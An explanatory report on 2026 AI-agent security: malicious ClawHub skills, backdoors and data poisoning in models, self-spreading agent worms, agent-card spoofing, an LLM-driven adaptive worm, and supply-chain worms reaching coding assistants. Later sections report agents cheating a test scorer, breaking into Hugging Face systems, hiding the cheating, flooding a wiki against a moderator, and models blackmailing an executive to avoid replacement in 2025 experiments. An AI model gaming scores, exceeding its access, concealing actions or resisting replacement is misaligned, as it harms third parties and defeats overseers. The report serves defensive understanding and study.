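The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Many posed as tools for cryptocurrency, YouTube or share prices. Another 29 had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

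Most of these skills had professional-looking instructions claiming that the user first had to install another program. That program was the malware, and the skill itself contained none. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open. Koi identified the Mac version as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, documents and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

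The remaining six skills used other methods. Two did search a prediction market, but a command in the middle of the working code gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation would have missed it. A third skill, disguised as a weather tool, sent the attacker the file where OpenClaw kept its access keys.

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by a Chinese security company's emergency response team, gives a higher count of 1,184 malicious packages up to 5 February. They came from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Antiy counted every malicious package that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those already removed, while Koi's first figure came from one audit. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, and seven accounts released 386 on 31 January.

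The number of victims is much less certain. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available, with 14,285 downloads between them. But according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers inflated download counts to push their skills up the rankings. A download also does not prove that anyone ran the malware.

It is also debatable how much of this was an attack on AI. Antiy describes a trick on people: engineers were used to installing extra components for AI tools, so they saw nothing odd in one more. But an agent with permission to run commands could install the component itself. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found a fake prerequisite in 607 of them. It concluded that most of the skills were familiar software supply-chain abuse in a new setting. A few did depend on a model following written instructions, including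 two that rewrote the agent's identity and goals.

Deleting a skill did not always end the attack. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that some skills posing as automatic updaters added a scheduled task to the computer. The task kept contacting the attacker after the user deleted the skill.

ClawHub responded to the first reports by adding two scanners, VirusTotal and its own ClawScan. Unit 42 then studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five harmful skills still available, which OpenClaw deleted after Unit 42 reported them. Two used the old fake-prerequisite trick. A third had 22 megabytes of filler in its instruction file, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. A fourth pooled cryptocurrency from many agents to launch a new token, which the skill's operator bought first at the lowest price.

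The fifth skill was harder to judge from its files. It was presented as a source of advice on banks and brokers. Each time an agent used it, the skill downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server. Its instructions told the agent always to use the links on the list, which carried the publisher's referral tracking. The publisher could change what the agent recommended, or send users to a different site, without editing the skill on ClawHub.

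Scanners also give conflicting results. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw marketplace after its boom, compared three scanners on the 61,990 skills that all of them covered and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. Someone who relies on a pass from one scanner could therefore often have got a different verdict from another. The disagreement doesn't show how many skills are dangerous, because scanners can raise false alarms as well as miss malware.

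### Triggers trained into a model

A skill can also include its own model. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites *BadSkill*, an April 2026 paper on backdoors in models inside skills. Reading the skill's instructions or scripts would not reveal such a backdoor, because it is in the model's weights.

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the real next token in each training text slightly more likely. An attacker can add texts in which a rare phrase always comes before the behaviour they want. With enough of these texts, the model learns to produce that behaviour after the phrase. The phrase hardly ever occurs in other texts, so the model's behaviour without it stays almost the same.

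BadAgent, an attack from 2024, did this through fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. When the trigger appeared, the agent took actions the attacker wanted, including unsafe tool calls. Truong-Le and colleagues judged that further fine-tuning on clean data gave only limited protection. To use this method, an attacker must control the fine-tuning data or persuade people to use a model he has already altered.

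Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, may offer an easier way in, because much of its text comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 such documents were enough. The study was a joint project of UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI.

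The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began like ordinary text, then had the trigger and random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. This may be because larger models learn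 from fewer examples, which would offset the greater amount of clean text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase, so it would have done well on an ordinary safety test.

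The pretraining result is less alarming than the small number of documents makes it seem. Gibberish from the home-care assistant would be a nuisance, but to open the door for a burglar, a backdoored model would have to recognise the right moment and write a correct tool call. Souly and colleagues did not test anything like that. In other pretraining experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they write that earlier studies are inconclusive on this point.

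Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. In its view, attackers' main difficulty is getting a chosen document into the training set, rather than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. It considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the developer can examine both the data and the trained model after the attacker has acted. This helps only if the developer does examine them, and a family or small company that downloads a finished model usually has no training data to check.

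Testing the model does not make up for the missing data. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, too many for a tester to try, and a trigger could also be a date or a combination of circumstances.

### What a verified origin can prove

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a particular secret key. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with the key. Anyone can later check whether the file still has the same fingerprint. A provenance record also lists where the file came from, who built it and which components went into it.

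These checks would have made several of the attacks above harder. If the agent's software stored the fingerprint of a tool description when the user approved it, a changed description would no longer match, and the software could prompt the user to approve it again. Signed skills would help users tell ClawHub's real software from the 29 imitations. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no marketplace linked publications to a verified identity, so nobody could tell the 12 ClawHavoc accounts from honest newcomers in advance. If ClawHub had verified its publishers, investigators who found one malicious skill could have traced the same person's other accounts. Provenance records also help with cleanup, because they show which systems contain a component later found to be bad.

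But a signature covers only the contents of a file, not what the file will do. A criminal can sign his own malware or steal an honest publisher's credentials, as malware that spreads between software packages sometimes does. The skill with the list of financial products could have carried a valid signature throughout, because its publisher could change the advice without changing the signed file.

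Updates cause a similar problem. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) warns that an installed extension becomes part of what the agent trusts, and that an update the user accepts can change the agent's behaviour in an attacker's favour. A user who refuses all updates keeps the version he has checked but misses security fixes.

Even an honest publisher can sign something dangerous. Suppose a developer trains a model on text collected from the web, including 250 poisoned documents that give the model a backdoor. When the developer signs the weights, the signature correctly shows who made the model and that nobody has altered it since, but the backdoor was already there. Similarly, a memory entry may correctly record that the assistant saved a note from a certain travel site, even if the booking company in the note is fake.

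Unit 42 recommends checking how a skill behaves by reading its source files line by line and comparing its network connections with those in its documentation. Such checks can miss code that waits for a trigger. Few of the proposed defences have good evidence behind them. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack. Researchers had tested 278 of these and found strong protection in 32. Limiting a skill's permissions, however, does not depend on detecting the malicious part. A skill that compares electricity tariffs cannot copy the patient's mail if the software never gives it access to her mailbox.

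## How one compromised system infects others

The false note about a replacement carer could pass from the home-care assistant to the care agency's agent. Researchers have demonstrated three ways such a problem can spread. In a prompt worm, an injected instruction makes an agent pass the same instruction to other agents. In a false-identity attack, the attacker poses as a pharmacy or a travel agent, and agents that trust this identity act on the attacker's messages without having to repeat them. AI-driven malware uses a language model to work out how to break into the next machine, which may not run an AI agent.

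### Instructions that agents repeat

Morris II, a worm demonstrated by researchers in 2024, spread through email assistants that searched old mail for useful passages whenever they wrote a reply. If the search returned an email containing the worm, the assistant copied the worm's instruction into its reply, and the recipient's assistant could then do the same. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worm stopped once the search no longer returned the poisoned email, and that it never gave an attacker lasting control of an assistant. Deng and colleagues note that Prompt Infection, also from 2024, showed that an injection can travel in messages between language models.

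Zhang and colleagues built a more persistent worm for OpenClaw, the personal agent with the skill marketplace that criminals filled with malware in early 2026. OpenClaw loads a file of operating rules at the start of every session, and the model treats these rules as coming from its owner. An infected agent in a group chat suggests that a new agent add some set-up steps to this file. If the new agent agrees, it carries out the steps each time it starts. One of the added rules makes it repeat the suggestion when it posts in a shared channel. If the home-care assistant shared a chat with the agents of the pharmacy and the care agency, any one of them could infect the other two.

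The researchers ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer, connected only by a simulated chat channel. The worm travelled through a link to a web page, a recommended skill or a direct message. It carried one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, or fetching further orders from the attacker's website. The researchers tested each combination of route and task 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in total. The infected agent had up to three attempts to persuade its target, each up to eight turns long.

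A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the instruction, carried out the harmful task after a restart and then passed the worm on when it answered a harmless message. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. These rates are far above those in the public competition, where an attacker had a single message and, in most scenarios, had to keep the attack hidden. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results are weak evidence of how those companies' models would respond.

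Zhang and colleagues started 90 chains of infection to see how far the worm could spread without help, and followed each for up to five hops from one agent to the next. They apparently ran these chains on MiniMax M2.5, the study's default model and the one most often compromised.

| Route | Success in the main trials, five models | Success per hop | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended skill | 82% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
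| Link to a web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Direct message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

A web page or skill stays the same as agents pass it on, but a direct message changes because each model writes it anew. After a few hops, an order from a coordinator had turned into a suggestion from a colleague, which the next agent was more likely to ignore.

In a separate test of 90 infections, restarting the agent five times never removed the instruction from the file. Blocking agents from running system commands prevented the harmful task in every trial, but the agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. An owner who checked only for damage would find nothing wrong with the agent while it infected others.

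Written warnings in the agent's rules had a moderate effect. The most specific one, which told the agent never to change its own files at a stranger's request, lowered the success rate on four models from 65% to 37%. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, a closed-off area whose contents disappear when the session ends, stopped the worm completely because the altered rules disappeared too. But none of the 82 readable configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. Those files came from people who publish their settings, and other owners may be more careful.

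An adapted version of the worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program that scans skills before installing them. It succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues expect lower success rates and slower spread outside the laboratory, where agents have other messages to process and a person may notice an odd request to change a file.

### Agents that pose as other agents

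The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) sets common rules for how agents from different companies find one another and hand over tasks, as MCP does for how agents use tools. An agent advertises itself with an agent card, which gives its name, its web address and what it can do. A model can compare several cards and choose where to send a task. In agent-card spoofing, an attacker publishes a card that resembles a legitimate agent's but gives the attacker's web address.

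Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested how easily wording affects that choice. They gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model a list of cards and 106 requests to book flights. The list included a duplicate of the ticket agent's card with a different address. When one card had a positive description and the other a negative one, the models chose the positive card about 98% of the time. That comparison overstates how easy the attack is, because no honest ticket agent would describe itself negatively. When the two descriptions were closer in tone, the models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time.

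Pasting the same description three times into one card also worked in about 90% of cases, but the models chose a shorter name over a longer one almost 97% of the time. Both models are old, and booking flights is only one kind of task, so current systems may choose differently. But the models had only the text of the cards to go by, and replacing the local test address with a random one made almost no difference.

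Suppose the home-care assistant chooses a false pharmacy agent in this way. It sends the agent the patient's list of tablets, and the agent falsely replies that one dose has changed. The assistant updates its reminders and tells the care agency's agent, which accepts the message because it comes from the patient's assistant. The attacker has deceived both agents, although neither repeated an instruction. Removing the false card would stop other agents from finding it, but the wrong dose would remain in both sets of records. A signed identity could show which company runs an agent, but not whether the dose it reports is right.

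### Malware that plans its own break-ins

The WannaCry worm, which disrupted the UK's National Health Service in 2017, spread through security flaws its makers had chosen in advance. Such a worm cannot enter a computer whose owner has fixed those flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that instead examines each machine and uses a language model to propose a weakness and write an attack for it. If the attack fails, the model receives the result and tries another approach. Once the worm controls the machine, it installs a copy of itself, which looks for further targets.

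Guan and colleagues do not name the model, but it was an open-weight one from 2025, which anyone can download. It is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the worm can run it on a captured machine, and copies of the worm on weaker machines can send their questions to that machine. An AI company could not stop such a worm by closing the attacker's account, because the attacker doesn't need one.

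The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. On average, it gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and installed a working copy on 20.4, or 62%. The paper's summary gives 73.8% instead of 70%, apparently because it divides by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified rather than the 33 machines. The longest chains of infection ran to seven generations, counting from the first machine.

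Only 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, and in most of the failures the model had chosen a suitable method but made a mistake in the code. The worm got as far as it did because many copies kept retrying machines that had resisted earlier attempts. It spread fairly steadily at first, then slowed as the remaining targets were mostly difficult ones.

Three extra machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up the published advisories, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Many owners hadn't installed the patch for the flaw behind WannaCry, even though it had been available for months before the attack. A worm that can use an advisory within days would leave owners much less time to install a patch.

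The test network was unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, and none ran antivirus or other active protection. The worm may also have spread faster than it would in practice, because the researchers supplied its copies with a shared pool of processors. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up the model on a captured machine and succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The experiment shows that a worm run by a small, freely available model can spread from machine to machine, but not how far it would get in a well-defended company.

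### Two worms in the software supply chain

In May and June 2026, two worms called Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma spread among software developers and reached the settings of their AI coding assistants. Both were fairly conventional malware and spread mainly through packages, which are reusable pieces of code that developers download from public registries such as npm.

The security company Socket dates the start of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm to 29 April and suspects a group called TeamPCP, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026). On 11 May, the attacker published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of open-source software. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) explains that the worm spread by copying keys and passwords from a developer's computer, then using the stolen npm keys to publish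 infected versions of other packages the developer maintained. The attacker had exploited a fault in TanStack's automated publishing system, so the malicious TanStack packages carried valid signatures and provenance records.

The malware also added itself to the start-up settings of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, and the code editor VS Code. A security specialist quoted by VentureBeat said it would run again whenever the developer opened a project, even after he had removed the infected package. AgentWorm also used a start-up file, but it depended on a language model following the instructions in that file. Here the software ran a command directly, so training a model to resist injections would not have stopped the malware.

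This first wave included more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads, according to SC Media's summary of a report by the security project OWASP. The download count reflects how popular the packages were, not how many computers the worm infected. OpenAI was one of the victims. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories. The company replaced the certificates that identify its apps as genuine and found no evidence that the attacker had accessed user data.

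The Miasma worm followed at the end of May. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces one outbreak to a malicious editor extension that compromised a GitHub account. The attacker used the account to infect 32 packages and changed configuration files so that opening the same folders would infect other developers. Red Hat found no infected code in its products. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* reports that GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories where the worm had planted code that ran when developers opened a project in tools such as Claude Code or Cursor. On 9 June, someone published what they claimed was Miasma's complete source code. Dataminr (2026) says it targets 15 coding agents.

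Both worms benefited from incomplete clean-ups. Grafana Labs, a software company hit in the TanStack attack, thought it had replaced every stolen credential but had missed one. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that the attacker at Microsoft allegedly got in with credentials stolen a month earlier. Microsoft already knew the malware well. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) notes that the company's own threat researchers had published an analysis of Miasma on 2 June, shortly before the repositories went offline. Microsoft has since restored the repositories.

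### When an infection grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one case causes. The same idea works for agents:

*R* = contacts per day × chance the message is read × chance it takes hold × days until clean-up

If *R* is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the one before. If it is below 1, the infection dies out.

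Suppose an infected assistant messages ten other agents a day. The receiving models read 40% of these messages, because filters block some and nobody asks the model about others. Of the messages read, 8.5% cause an infection, which is the highest attack success rate for any model in the public competition. The owner notices and removes the infection after five days. Each infected assistant would then infect an average of 10 × 0.4 × 0.085 × 5 = 1.7 others. At that rate, a single infection would lead to about 200 new ones in the tenth round, as long as enough uninfected agents remained.

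If the owner cleaned up after two days, *R* would be 0.68, and one infected agent would lead to only about two further infections in total. In this example, the worm stops growing if clean-up takes less than about three days. It also stops growing if enough agents are protected. If a share *v* cannot catch the worm, *R* falls to 1.7 × (1 − *v*), which is below 1 once *v* exceeds 1 − 1/1.7, or about 41%. An asymptomatic carrier, which no longer does the harmful task but still sends the message that spreads the worm, counts as unprotected.

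All these inputs are illustrative, and the chance that the message takes hold is especially uncertain. With the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, *R* would be 0.1. With AgentWorm's 63%, it would be 12.6, although that rate comes from whole conversations rather than single messages. The 8.5% may be too high for a worm on the same model, because the competition's attackers needed the agent to misbehave only once, whereas a worm also needs it to pass the instruction on.

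Zhang and colleagues also give reproduction numbers, from 2.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 4.2 for MiniMax M2.5. They calculate these by multiplying each model's success rate by an assumed five contacts per round. The results are for new infections in one round, not over the whole time an agent stays infected, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.7 above.

### Many agents, one model

The calculation assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently of the others. Even with an *R* of 1.7, a worm that starts in one agent would then die out by chance about 30% of the time, because the first few infected agents might infect no others. Agents built on the same model don't fit this assumption. If they also have similar instructions and tools, a message that works on one of them is more likely to work on the next.

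An average of 8.5% can hide this. In an extreme case, 8.5% of the wordings an attacker might try would work on every agent that used a certain model, and the rest would work on none. A worm with a wording that works would have an *R* of 10 × 0.4 × 1 × 5 = 20, while any other worm would have an *R* of 0 and would not spread. The average *R* would still be 1.7, although no worm would have that value. An attacker who has practised on his own copy of the model can start with a wording that works.

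Repeated attempts in the AgentWorm trials were not independent. The first attempt on GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, succeeded in 48% of trials. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would have succeeded in 86% of trials, but the measured figure was 56% because later attempts seldom worked after the first had failed. Trials on the same model still had different outcomes. When the worm reached GLM-5 through a web link and was meant to collect information about the computer, it succeeded in 54% of 50 trials. In small tests by Qiao and colleagues, several agents ran on the same older model, and a prompt that worked on one tended to work on the others. But when one agent revealed a secret in the conversation, the other two did not repeat it.

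Using a variety of models could keep a worm from reaching everyone. This helps less if the same wording works on many models, and in the competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others too. A worm on a web page or in a skill could also include different wordings for different models.

### Who is connected to whom

Whether a worm survives can depend on how many contacts agents have. Zhang and colleagues simulated a network of 40,000 agents in which a cleaned-up agent could catch the worm again. With five contacts per round and owners cleaning up 5% of infected agents each round, the simulation settled at 95% to 97% of agents infected, depending on the model. When owners cleaned up half of the infected agents each round, 37% to 58% of agents were still infected. At that faster clean-up rate, the worm survived with two contacts per round and died out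 only with one.

The simulation unrealistically gives every agent the same number of contacts. The home-care assistant writes to a pharmacy, a care agency and a few others, while the pharmacy's agent may write to hundreds of patients' assistants. An agent with many contacts is more likely to catch a worm and passes it on to more agents. Deng and colleagues cite NetSafe, a 2024 study that argues that the safety of a group of agents depends on the paths between them as well as on how robust each one is.

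Suppose that 90 of 100 agents have five contacts a day and the other ten have 55, so the average is still ten. If agents receive messages in proportion to how many they send, more than half of all messages go to the ten busy agents. The average newly infected agent then has 32.5 contacts a day, and *R* rises from 1.7 to about 5.5. Cleaning up in two days would lower *R* only to 2.2. Owners who protected agents at random would need to protect about 82% of them to stop the infection from growing.

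Protecting only the ten busy agents would work much better. The others would send 45% of their messages to one another, or 2.25 a day each, and *R* would fall to about 0.4. Whoever runs the pharmacy's agent can therefore do more to stop a worm than any single patient can. In a real network, the busy agents may be hard to identify from outside, and protecting them would not protect a patient who receives the worm directly from an attacker.

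Moltbook is a large network of AI agents outside the laboratory. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site where agents post and comment while people only read. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) collected the early studies of the site. One of them examined 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first three days and found 506 attempted prompt injections, or about one for every 45 items. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed an injection or passed it on.

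The agents on Moltbook were less connected than the site's size suggested. Most comments never received a reply, and the few replies usually came within seconds. Discussions on Reddit, a similar site for people, went deeper and lasted longer. A worm that needed a long conversation to persuade its target would have had few opportunities on Moltbook. One that needed only a single post might have done better, because an agent can read a post without answering it.

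Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 accounts each. A researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, because the site set no limit. An attacker could use such accounts to reach many more agents easily. The concentrated ownership could also help defenders, since one owner who cleaned up his system might clear dozens of infected accounts at once.

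## When the system's own goals and scores reward harm

An AI system can cause harm even when nobody has attacked it, by taking a harmful route to a goal that people gave it. An assistant did this when it removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, as did hundreds of OpenAI's own agents when they broke into another company's servers during a test in July 2026.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. It can be harmless. In 2016, OpenAI described a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. An agent connected to the internet can look for shortcuts in many more places, including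 systems that belong to other people.

### When a harmful action pays

An objective that leaves out harm gives it no weight. Suppose the home-care assistant earns one point for every pound it saves on heating. Turning off the bedroom radiator on a January night saves £3 and earns three points. The score doesn't include the patient's comfort or health, so turning the radiator off scores higher even if it saves only a few pence.

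A penalty for harm changes this only if somebody detects the harm. Let *G* be the extra reward from the harmful action over the best harmless one, *P* the penalty, and *q* the probability of detection. On average, the harmful action earns *G* − *qP* more, so the objective favours harm whenever *G* is greater than *qP*. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, it favours harm if the probability of detection is below 10%.

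| Chance of detection | Gain | Average penalty | Advantage of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15% | 10 | 15 | −5 |

False alarms weaken the penalty. If the checker also punishes 6% of harmless actions, the harmless route loses 6 points on average. If it catches 15% of harmful actions, the harmful route loses 15 points on average but gains 10, for a net loss of 5, so it scores one point higher than the harmless route.

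The gain from cheating also depends on what honest work would earn. If a task is worth 10 points and honest work usually earns 8, cheating adds only 2, and a detection rate above 2% makes it a losing choice. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing and cheating adds the full 10. The penalty can also make concealment worthwhile. When cheating adds 10 points, an agent that lowers its chance of detection from 15% to 5% turns an average loss of 5 points into an average gain of 5.

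This calculation describes what training or selection rewards, and does not prove that any model reasons this way. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at tasks and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model happens to try a harmful shortcut that scores well, that shortcut can become more common even if the model never compares a gain with a penalty. A company can produce the same effect by testing several models and keeping the one with the highest score. The calculation leaves out outsiders who pay for harm and pressure from competitors, both of which can increase the gain.

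### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must write an attack that uses this flaw and retrieves a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability.

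Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions allowed attacks only through the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But the test's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through that flaw.

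OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, each supposed to work alone. Some of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found traces of other agents and started leaving them messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers.

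Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, whose servers might hold records of earlier runs that would show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined in.

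The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scoring did not involve reading the records, and the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags. They cheated even though they believed they would be caught, and that belief led them to put far more work into hiding the cheating, which did most of the damage to others.

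According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production units that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, took passwords and keys, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified a private repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached the live service. During the attack, they used an account at another company and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its agents.

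### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier runs, and 21 in helping other agents. The primary motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%.

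These figures are uncertain because they came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran some of the attacking agents. The investigators did not have time to check its work closely and could not rule out that it had misled them. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were instead looking for solutions online. The scorer explanation fits the rest of the evidence better. Many of the agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, and they could already produce the flag, so a solution would have been of little use. But the two motives are hard to separate, because a record of an earlier run could contain a solution and also show how the scorer had judged it.

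In the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents often wrote in their reasoning that the behaviour was unintended, and the investigators found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." This is evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

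A few agents did hold back. One identified the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset for access, but dropped the idea after a different agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulation of a person. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

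### Anthropic's tests and a German wiki

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

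A less technical case had already occurred on DSE Wiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the site had received only about ten edits in the previous 20 years. According to Willison, AI agents first posted lists of links there on 24 May 2026. The agents apparently had to answer web-search questions within a time limit, and they used the wiki to leave information for one another. In the week from 16 June, they made about 13,000 edits.

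A volunteer moderator thought the pages were spam and deleted about 100 a day, while the agents created about 400. The moderator worked in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". They also replaced the front page with their own links, and the moderator had to restore it nine times. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Business Today (2026) estimates that the moderator spent tens of hours on this work.

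OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The agents didn't need to break into DSE Wiki to cause this harm. A score based on quick, correct answers doesn't account for the evenings a volunteer loses.

There may be more such cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are small, and many have not been independently confirmed. Januschewsky's *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (2026) reports a more substantial complaint, made on 5 October by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation said that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and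 burdened its servers with millions of requests.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

A year before these incidents, Anthropic had tested whether a model would harm people to protect its goal. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional business. In the best-known scenario, the model had the goal of promoting American competitiveness and read the company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had a different goal, and that the same executive was having an affair.

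Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between goals, the blackmail stopped. Instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

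Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The model had only a few emails to read, including those revealing the affair and the planned replacement, and the researchers had left it few other ways to protect its goal. Some models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The difference shows that the model's behaviour depended heavily on how it interpreted the situation, but not which rate would apply in a real company. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in actual use.

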